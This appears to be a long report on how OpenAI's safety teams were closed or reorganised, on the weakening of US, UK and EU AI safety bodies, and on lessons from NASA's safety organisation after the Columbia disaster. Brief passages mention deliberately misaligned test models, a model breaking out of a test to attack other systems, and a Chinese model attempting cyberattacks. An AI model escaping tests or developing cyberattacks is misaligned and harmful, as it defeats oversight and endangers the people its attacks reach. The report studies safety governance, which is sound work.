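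Some information should stay secret for longer. Details of an AI company's infrastructure could help attackers, and an executive's email may contain private information about other people. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, told his followers that no law he knew of protects employees who take information to private safety groups, and that the law probably shouldn't protect them. A good argument for this view is that if employees could give secrets to any outside group they trusted, a company would have little control over where the secrets went, and some of those groups would be careless.

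Employees can usually describe a danger without revealing technical secrets. For example, a researcher can say that a company is not monitoring its models in testing without explaining how the models work. A confidentiality rule that forbids even this does more to protect the company from embarrassment than to protect anyone from harm. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details. That criticism is fair, but such agreements may prevent people from giving details and so make their warnings look weaker than they are.

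Secrecy rules are also fairer when the people they cover know them in advance. This matters most for someone like Korbak, whose job was to talk to outsiders about a sensitive incident. A company that hires an evaluator can write down what staff may tell the evaluator, who approves exceptions and which messaging apps staff may use. Otherwise, the company will struggle to distinguish a breach from an honest mistake.

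An accusation of mishandling information is also very hard for outsiders to check, because the evidence is confidential. OpenAI could let someone outside its management, such as a board committee or an agreed arbitrator, see the evidence and hear the researchers' answers without making any of it public. The three researchers addressed their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. One of the rumoured charges is about sharing a board-level memo, and they say management never raised it with them, so they have had no chance to answer it.

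## What has happened to safety teams inside AI companies?

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, but it has more often reorganised its safety teams and moved their staff to other jobs. Between May 2024 and February 2026 it closed three teams that worked on safety or on the long-term effects of AI. In July 2026 it put its remaining safety staff under an executive who also runs research. By the end of that month, according to the Financial Times, it had broken up a fourth team, Preparedness.

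### Superalignment

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the usual methods at the time relied on people to judge a system's answers. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that those methods would fail for systems much smarter than the people judging them, and the team had four years to find better ones.

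The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a huge scale. It would use other AI systems to help judge work that people could not check, and would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to test whether its methods caught them.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned a couple of days later, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI then told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The team had lasted just over ten months.

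*Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (Holmes) reports that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that safety work needed a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. Leike's explanation was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time.

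OpenAI seems to have been losing interest in research on systems that did not exist yet. A long-range unit is especially vulnerable to that change because it has nothing to contribute to the next product. Lawfare sets out another reading, that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risks seriously, but this seems too broad because the company kept its Preparedness team, which tested current models for such risks.

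### What did the 20% pledge mean?

When OpenAI announced the team, it promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and it matters as much as salaries for this kind of research.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings. Executives routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

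It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise because, according to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the remaining 14% to 17% in the fourth. OpenAI was in breach almost at once under the first interpretation, but under the last, nobody could have shown a breach before mid-2026, two years after the team was dissolved.

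The promise also covered a fixed amount of compute, a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity had doubled every year, a rate invented for illustration, even a steady 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, with Superalignment as its "chief basic research bet", so it could have argued that other teams' work counted too.

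None of this helps OpenAI's case much, because a team that had received most of what it asked for would have had little reason to argue about percentages. But the pledge's vague wording explains why it gave the team so little protection. OpenAI had publicly committed itself to the work, and executives still decided each quarter whether to fund it.

Sutskever, the team's patron, had also lost his influence. He never returned to work after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Kahn's sources said he was the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments over compute. Five of them said the compute shortage got worse in his absence, while one said it had existed from the beginning. Both may be true, because scarce chips would have caused some refusals anyway, and without Sutskever the team had nobody who could contest them.

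About 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of AGI (AI as capable as people) at OpenAI were still there in August 2024, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher quoted by Fortune (2024). These figures are a rough estimate from a critic of the company who had left in April. He thought people were "sort of individually giving up", not leaving as a group. Some had left before the team closed, so the figures don't show how many left because of the closure.

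### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024 and announced the closure of AGI Readiness, the company's team for advice on preparing for AGI. He was the team's senior adviser and had previously run policy research at OpenAI. He left because he wanted more freedom to publish, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*. The team's size and exact starting date are unclear.

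OpenAI gave part of the work to its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji (Fortune, 2024), and spread the other staff among existing teams. Brundage was also handing some projects to a new team called Mission Alignment. At least one colleague who had worked on policy with him soon left too, because they saw no place at the company to continue that kind of work.

Brundage, whose job at OpenAI was to assess readiness for AGI, said on leaving that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", as quoted in the AI newsletter Obsolete. There is no sign that OpenAI forced him out for this unwelcome conclusion, though he did complain of limits on what he could publish.

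Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, on 25 September 2024. Its task was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported its closure in February 2026. The company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". A spokesperson described the change as routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company.

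OpenAI probably lost much less safety work when it closed Mission Alignment than when it closed Superalignment in 2024. Mission Alignment's seven people promoted the company's mission and could not have replaced the 25 who did technical research on Superalignment. News reports still often treat the later closure as a repeat of the earlier one. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, placed it in a line that began with Superalignment, and Gizmodo suggested that Mission Alignment was Superalignment's successor. More worryingly, any of Brundage's projects that went to Mission Alignment had to find a new home again about 15 months later. Achiam resigned in July 2026, five months into his new role.

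### Safety moves under research

Most of OpenAI's remaining safety staff worked in an organisation called Safety Systems. Johannes Heidecke had run it since 2024, when he succeeded Lilian Weng, and his work covered model alignment and tests for dangerous abilities. On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that he was leaving and that safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems under her.

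This changed who safety staff report to, but it didn't close a team. It matters because safety staff have to judge models that researchers built, and Glaese is now responsible for both groups. If a test finds a problem that would delay a launch, she has to weigh her safety staff's warning against her researchers' schedule.

The change may have removed less independence than it seems. Stan notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader, so safety can't have been very firmly separated from research beforehand. Glaese was also already head of alignment, so OpenAI gave its safety teams to someone who knew the subject.

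Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August. Including Heidecke and Achiam, four senior people left in about two months. Few of the people who had run the formal structure a year earlier were still there.

### Did OpenAI close Preparedness?

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, a professor on leave from MIT, according to Techyes (2023). The team was to assess risks including biological weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves. In December, OpenAI (2023) adopted a Preparedness Framework that gave the team a formal role and set limits on developing or releasing risky models.

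The team rarely kept a leader for long.

| Period | Head | What the head did next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | Worked on AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Became an "intern" on an OpenAI healthcare team |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | Apparently vacant | |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Moved to work on AI that improves itself |

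OpenAI did not announce either of the first two departures. When Obsolete asked about Candela's in April 2025, a spokesperson said that preparedness work was now spread across several teams covering areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, had taken over governance. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness within Safety Systems (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI then hired Scandinaro from Anthropic, a rival AI company.

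The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks. The timing looked bad because OpenAI had recently disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Brockman said the wider restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

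OpenAI denied the report on 18 August, the same day it announced that it had paused AI training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). A spokesperson said the team still existed and had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget apologised for its earlier article in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and wrote that Scandinaro's departure from the role was understood to be the only change. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when The Next Web updated its own.

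Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, and neither names a successor to Scandinaro. They disagree about whether those leaders and their staff still make up one team. A shared budget, a staff list or regular joint assessments would support OpenAI's account that they do. If the leaders are connected only by reporting to the head of safety, then Preparedness is a label for part of Safety Systems, and it would be fair to call the change a dispersal. Outsiders can't tell which is true, and the spokesperson's statement is compatible with either.

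The 2025 reply to Obsolete also casts doubt on the July 2026 date. If OpenAI had already spread the work across several teams by the time of that reply, it may have dispersed the original team 15 months before the Financial Times reported it, and hired Scandinaro to coordinate the remaining work. Almost nobody treated the earlier change as a closure, perhaps because it became public only as news of one man's new job.

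The framework has outlasted these changes. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders approve or reject them. The Next Web therefore overstates the Preparedness team's role, at least in its last year, when it says the team decided when a model was too dangerous. But OpenAI no longer seems to have one person below the head of safety whose whole job is to put the different risks together.

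### Earlier closures at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Other technology companies had closed similar teams before OpenAI did. Most were ethics teams, which worried more about bias and other harms from existing products than about catastrophes.

Twitter's machine-learning ethics team had published evidence of bias in the site's photo-cropping software. It lost nearly all its staff in November 2022, when Elon Musk dismissed around half of Twitter's employees about a week after buying the company. Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team, which had about 30 people in 2020, elsewhere in 2022. It laid off the last seven or so in March 2023, while it was hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products, but kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company rules. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and sent most of the staff to the group building its generative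 AI products.

These cases had different triggers. Twitter had a new owner who was making cuts across the company, and Microsoft was making general layoffs. At Meta, as at OpenAI, most team members kept their jobs but lost their separate team.

### Teams that have lasted

Some safety teams have lasted much longer. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, had a technical safety group by November 2017, when its researchers, including Leike, published a set of simple test environments for unsafe behaviour. The group survived DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google's other main AI laboratory and published a long plan for AGI safety in April 2025.

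Anthropic has had an interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, since the company's first year, 2021, and the team was still publishing major results in 2025. Google's Ethical AI team continued even after the company forced out or fired both of its leaders.

Safety work at both DeepMind and Anthropic has had a senior patron who stayed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has worked on safety since the company's early years, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads its interpretability work. Former OpenAI safety staff also started Anthropic, so the team has not had to convince its bosses that the subject matters. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI, but he lost his position within five months of setting up Superalignment. Two surviving teams are too few to prove that a founder's support is what makes a team last, but they fit the pattern at the Office of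 Net Assessment, where Andrew Marshall stayed for four decades.

### Endings per team-year

Precise start dates are missing for several teams. The lifespans below assume that AGI Readiness began in January 2024, and those for Safety Systems start around mid-2024, when Heidecke took over. For the DeepMind and Anthropic teams, they run only to the 2025 publications just mentioned.

| Team | Start | End | Years |
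|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | 0.9 |
| AGI Readiness | January 2024 (assumed) | October 2024 | 0.8 |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | February 2026 | 1.4 |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | July 2026, disputed | 2.8, or 3.1 so far |
| Safety Systems | By mid-2024 | Still exists | At least 2.4 |
| DeepMind's technical safety group | By November 2017 | Active in April 2025 | At least 7.3 |
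| Anthropic's interpretability team | By December 2021 | Active in March 2025 | At least 3.3 |

The yearly rate, calculated as for government agencies, depends heavily on which teams go into it.

| Teams counted | Endings | Team-years | Endings per team-year | Chance of lasting a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four, if Preparedness ended | 4 | 5.9 | 0.68 | 51% |
| First four, if Preparedness continues | 3 | 6.2 | 0.48 | 62% |
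| First four and Safety Systems, if Preparedness ended | 4 | 8.3 | 0.48 | 62% |
| All seven, if Preparedness ended | 4 | 18.9 | 0.21 | 81% |

Adding three teams that did not close cuts the closure rate by more than two-thirds. There must be many more such teams, because every large AI company has staff who test models or study their risks.

Leaving out surviving teams can inflate the closure rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose the industry has 20 safety teams. Over three years, six close after an average of 18 months, and the other 14 survive. That is 6 closures in 51 team-years, or about 0.12 a year. Now suppose reporters cover every closure but only two of the survivors. A count based on news coverage would find 6 closures in 15 team-years, or 0.40 a year, more than three times the true rate.

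Even if the four OpenAI teams were a random sample with a constant risk of ending, four endings in 5.9 team-years would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.7 endings per team-year. The endings also weren't independent, because the same few executives made the decisions. The figures therefore describe OpenAI's recent history and are a poor basis for predicting how long a new team at another company will last. Still, separate safety teams at OpenAI seem to have had much shorter lives than a typical British advisory body, whose risk of abolition was roughly 9% a year.

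### Leaders, chips and the stock market

Every ending at OpenAI came with a change of leader, but units often survived such a change. The five OpenAI units had eight changes of leader between them, counting the joint exit of Sutskever and Leike as one, and only three or four led to an ending. Preparedness carried on in some form after Mądry and Candela, and Safety Systems did so after Weng and Heidecke.

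The order of events also differs from case to case. Brundage chose to leave, and his team closed at the same time. Achiam lost his team and received a new title in the same reorganisation, so his move can't have caused the closure. Leike resigned after months of refused requests, which suggests that the loss of support drove him out and then ended his team.

When a safety team's leader leaves, the company effectively has to decide whether it still wants the team. OpenAI replaced Heidecke immediately, though only with an interim head. When its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, left in August 2026, it named Dali Rajic as her successor, according to Axios. It appointed nobody to rebuild Superalignment or AGI Readiness, and has named no new head of preparedness. These choices are better evidence of its priorities than the resignations are. Safety leaders can also find work at a competitor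 quickly, as John Schulman did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, so a company that neglects a team may soon lose its leader and have to make this decision.

Competition for compute is a good explanation for why Superalignment was dissolved, but it does not fit the other cases well. Training and testing large models takes many chips, and product teams could not use the ones Superalignment was using. AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment needed very little compute. Closing them saved a few salaries at a company whose yearly revenue was heading for tens of billions of dollars, so cost-cutting is a poor explanation, as it was for the Office of Technology Assessment.

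OpenAI's planned stock market listing can explain only the later changes, because the company closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness in 2024, well before the preparations of 2026. OpenAI described its summer 2026 changes as streamlining before the listing, and Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on the core business. Managers were plainly not singling out safety, since the company had already closed Sora, its video app, and Dresser and the former chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, left at about the same time as the safety leaders. A listing might still hurt safety teams more than others, because they bring in no revenue to show investors, but the changes at OpenAI that summer are very little evidence for that.

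OpenAI has tended to explain these closures as ordinary reorganisation, and that explanation has some merit. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reports that one executive's medical leave set off a wider reshuffle in April 2026. The Next Web reported that twelve executives had left by mid-August. OpenAI also created these teams in quick succession in 2023 and 2024, and a company that sets up teams so readily will probably be quick to close some of them.

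Testing this explanation would require figures on how long OpenAI's product and research teams last, and none are public. If those teams also tend to disappear within 18 months, its safety teams are no more fragile than the rest of the company. Reorganisation explains why OpenAI's teams change often, but not where the work ends up. Superalignment's researchers moved into the wider research arm in 2024, and the rest of the safety organisation came under a vice-president of research in 2026. If these moves were only chance, a future reorganisation should be about as likely to move safety staff back out.

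## What has happened to AI safety bodies in government?

Governments began to set up their own AI safety teams a few months after OpenAI announced Superalignment. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in early November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Commission created an AI Office in early 2024. All three still exist, though the two institutes have new names and the American one has lost much of its influence.

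### 20 January 2025

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Commerce announced the institute two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and used it to do testing the order required. But the order did not mention the institute. When President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, the institute lost much of its political purpose but kept its staff and budget.

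The AI Safety and Security Board at the Department of Homeland Security did worse, losing all its members on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. The order had told the department to create the board, which advised on the use of AI in power grids and other critical infrastructure. Its first 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. The department's acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all current memberships of the department's advisory committees, saying he wanted to eliminate the misuse of resources. Members could apply to come back.

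Huffman's memo also removed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated how major hacks happened. In 2024 the board concluded that avoidable failures at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. By January 2025 it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese government that had broken into American telephone companies. The dismissals ended that inquiry before the board could report its findings.

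A new administration can reasonably want its own advisers, and the FBI and other agencies were also investigating Salt Typhoon. But those agencies mainly try to catch hackers and secure networks, while the review board's job was to explain in public what had gone wrong. Saving money is a weak reason for dismissing part-time advisers, as it was when Nixon let his science committee lapse. Much as Nixon had done, Huffman left the board without members while the order behind it stayed in force.

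### Dropping the word "safety"

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025, and the administration did not include the institute in that month's AI summit in Paris. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release gave the institute a new name, still including "safety", and largely the same responsibilities.

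Five days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that national security had been a pretext for "censorship and regulations", MeriTalk reported. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

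The centre was renamed a second time, to CAISSI, because Trump ordered the executive branch in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term the Commerce Department says better captures the technology's promise. The change had little to do with the centre itself.

The institute's duties changed more than the 2025 draft suggested. MeriTalk listed the initial ones in 2024, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the current ones.

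| Task | In 2024 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Safety evaluations of models and systems | Unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons |
| Guidelines | Evaluating and reducing risks, including ways to authenticate content and detect AI-made content | Measuring and improving security |
| Foreign models | Not among the initial duties | Capabilities, hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
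| Work abroad | Building a network with other countries' institutes | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments |

The tests for dangerous abilities carried over, and so did some of the people who ran them. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre also still leads a group, set up in 2024, that brings in testers from the defence, energy and health agencies. Work on AI-made content is no longer on the centre's list of tasks, and much of the list now concerns competition with China.

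The published reports changed in a similar way. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly published the results of tests they had run on new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release. Since the renaming, the centre's most prominent reports have covered Chinese models that were already public, including two from DeepSeek. A report on a Chinese model's weaknesses is useful to American businesses, and the White House can welcome it much more easily than a report that might delay an American launch.

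Dropping "safety" from its name probably helped the centre survive 2025. It let a hostile administration claim a change of direction without firing the testers, although nobody can know whether Lutnick would otherwise have closed the institute. The new name did not protect the centre from what happened in 2026.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military's use of its models. Burns had not had time to write anything the administration might object to, so the suspicion was based on Burns's previous employer.

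The next director, Chris Fall, lasted three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Fall resigned in July and that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was acting director. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called Fall's exit a resignation in one part of a letter to Lutnick and an ousting in another. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

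The White House was also taking more control. Reuters relayed a report that in about April, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In June, Cairncross and other administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its findings, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

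Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let the centre publish where possible, arguing that its reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The halt was only partial. In July the centre and its British counterpart released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and NIST lists an assessment of another, GLM-5.2, which came out in mid-June. Khanna complained more narrowly that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had told the centre to study these in its own 2025 AI plan. Outsiders can't tell what rule now determines which findings are published.

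The centre's budget is small and insecure. ABC News puts it at $10 million a year and Transformer at about $15 million. The difference is a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, which provides "up to" $10 million for the centre but "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research. Commerce could therefore spend less than $10 million on the centre.

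### Who tests models before release?

In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers could give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. The three agencies must consult several other offices, including the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces the order with comments.

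Daniel Remler of CNAS found it "a mystery" that the centre was not at least a co-leader. Gizmodo reported that some officials also thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. There is a good case for involving the NSA, which knows far more about hacking and can handle secret evidence. Budd accepted this and wanted it and the centre to work together. But the order's tests cover only hacking, so biological and chemical risks, which are both on the centre's list, would still need another tester.

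The centre has some role in the new system, but it is unclear how large. Rozen (2026) reported in August, in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, that the administration had settled the details but had not disclosed how it would measure or report the results. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

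An earlier episode suggests that testing a model gives the centre little say over what happens to it. The Commerce Department, which housed the centre, formally made the decision to impose export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre had apparently tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer reports that the centre's findings had little influence and that the decision came out of a struggle among the president's advisers and business leaders.

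The White House planned in October to take three senior officials from the centre and have them report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce, which is plausible because so many offices now share the work. The centre's name and some of its functions have already changed. If the whole centre moved to the White House, its location would change too, and it might count as having ended under the rule Lewis used for federal agencies.

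### Bills without a law

Members of both parties have tried since 2024 to write the centre into law.

| Bill | Money for the centre | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, 2024 | Not the main dispute | Approved by a Senate committee on a voice vote, never passed |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, February 2026 | Not the main dispute | Reintroduced by two senators from each party |
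| AI Security and Innovation Act, June 2026 | $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 | Approved unanimously by the House Science Committee |
| Great American AI Act, 2026 | $300 million over 2027 to 2029 | Discussion draft by June, not yet introduced in July |

MeriTalk reported the second Senate attempt, and Cybersecurity Dive reported the $300 million. The largest bill ran into trouble because most Democrats opposed its provision overriding many state AI laws. The Science Committee's bill avoids that dispute but offers much less money. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer's sources said a House rule capped the bill at $20 million.

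The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The bill will expire if it has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is unusual because the centre tests OpenAI's models. Companies have reasons to want a single expert office to deal with, especially one that cannot give them orders. Their support could help a bill pass, but it may be less reliable if Congress ever gives the centre the power to delay a model's release.

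### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute came through a change of government more easily. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who created it, lost office in July 2024. The new Labour government kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not look at bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued its work on dangerous AI abilities and added a team on criminal misuse.

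Both countries dropped "safety" from the names of their AI bodies within months of a new party taking power, but only the American body later lost its director and much of its freedom to publish. A body's name seems to matter much less than whether the government wants to hear its results.

The British institute has more than three times the American centre's staff. ABC News puts the institute's budget at about eight times the centre's $10 million, and Transformer puts it at almost six times $15 million. Both comparisons suggest a budget between $80 million and $90 million a year. Obernolte's $20 million would cover about a quarter of that.

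The British institute's testing is also more visible than the American centre's. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This is only rough evidence of who does better work, because companies choose what goes into these documents and the Americans may have reported problems privately. The joint test of Kimi K3 was an encouraging sign of cooperation between the testers, but it found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

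The British institute has no more legal power over companies than the American one, and no statute of its own. It is part of the government's science and technology department. In 2024 the responsible minister, Peter Kyle, promised to make it a separate legal body, but the legislation has not followed. Its strength comes from money and connections. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. A future prime minister could end these arrangements quickly.

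### Europe's office

Unlike the other two bodies, the EU's AI Office has work assigned to it by law. The AI Act of 2024 makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, and requires it to entrust that work to the office. The office also oversaw the drafting of a code of practice for developers, published in July 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine companies that break the rules.

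But the act protects the office's work better than the office itself. The Commission created the office by its own decision in January 2024, before the act became law, and the office is part of the Commission's staff, not a separate agency. The act defines references to the AI Office as references to the Commission, so the Commission would still have to supervise the models if it spread the office's staff among other departments.

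### What it would take to close each one

| Body | Closing the unit | Ending its tasks |
|---|---|---|
| American centre | An order from the commerce secretary | The same order |
| British institute | A decision by ministers | The same decision |
| EU AI Office | A new Commission decision | An amendment to the AI Act, agreed by the European Parliament and the member states' governments |

The European AI Office would be the hardest to close quickly in any meaningful way. The Commission would first have to propose changing the AI Act, and the Parliament and governments would then have to agree, which usually takes many months. The act can still change, however. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of it, although the same package would have given the AI Office more to supervise.

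Lutnick could close the American centre much faster. US spending laws normally require a department to notify the appropriations committees before it reorganises an office, but they do not require the committees' approval. The unanimous committee vote suggests that members would protest. The British institute has no more legal protection, but ministers who closed it would lose a much larger team that companies and other parts of government already use.

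If Congress passed the Science Committee's bill, an order could no longer lawfully abolish the American centre. But the White House could still choose the centre's director, limit what it published and leave it out of important decisions, as it did in 2026. Europe's office has a similar weakness, because the AI Act does not specify how many people the Commission must employ to do the work.

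## Does safety work hold up once the separate team is gone?

Companies that break up a safety team usually promise that other teams will continue its work, but no law like the EU's AI Act assigns those teams the work. Whether it stays effective depends partly on where the safety staff sit and partly on who pays them and can overrule them. Safety specialists can sit beside a company's engineers and still report to someone else. AI companies are too young to offer much evidence on this, but NASA and American banks have longer records.

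### The case for spreading safety staff out

An engineer who works with a model every day may notice odd behaviour weeks before a separate team runs its tests. Early advice is also easier to follow. If a specialist in biological risk objects while engineers are choosing the training data, they can leave out the dangerous material. If the same objection comes a week before launch, the company has to delay the product or argue that the risk is acceptable. The Next Web notes that a central team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, and that many security organisations have moved their analysts next to the engineers for this reason.

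NASA's history partly supports this view. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its seven astronauts, because foam insulation had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA's system safety engineers worked apart from mainstream engineering and lacked the influence to affect the shuttle's design. During the flight, safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but said little. A safety official who challenged the shuttle programme in a meeting usually faced people with more information and better means of analysis. A separate office that can't do its own technical work can offer little beyond general caution.

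### The case for keeping them together

Specialists in different teams each see one part of the risk. At an AI company, one lead may accept a model's hacking skills and another may accept its ability to work alone, but a model with both could break out of a test and attack other systems. Someone needs the time and standing to consider the two together.

Small risks also add up. NASA tracked 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them because it could not redesign or replace the parts. Suppose each waived hazard had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the shuttle on a given flight, a figure invented for illustration. An engineer signing one waiver could reasonably call that negligible. But if the hazards were independent, the combined risk would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^3233, or about 3.2%, which is one flight in 31. The Columbia Accident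 Investigation Board found that nobody in the programme's management was responsible for assessing the total risk. Since 2001 the programme had not required Boeing, the contractor that analysed hazards, to consider the shuttle as a whole.

Dispersed safety staff may also depend on the managers whose work they review. If the manager responsible for a launch date also sets a reviewer's pay, workload and next assignment, the reviewer can work out which findings are welcome without being told to keep quiet.

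### Who paid for safety at NASA

NASA had separate safety offices, but its programmes largely paid for them. Each programme "bought" safety services from the office at a field centre, so the programme's budget affected how much checking it got. The checkers' jobs also depended on the programme they checked. At the Johnson Space Center, one official held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The shuttle programme's manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had a safety staff of one.

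The Kennedy Space Center had dispersed its safety staff the most, assigning them to the directorate that prepared shuttles for flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this made them even more dependent on the shuttle programme, and that inspectors might become too familiar with the work they inspected.

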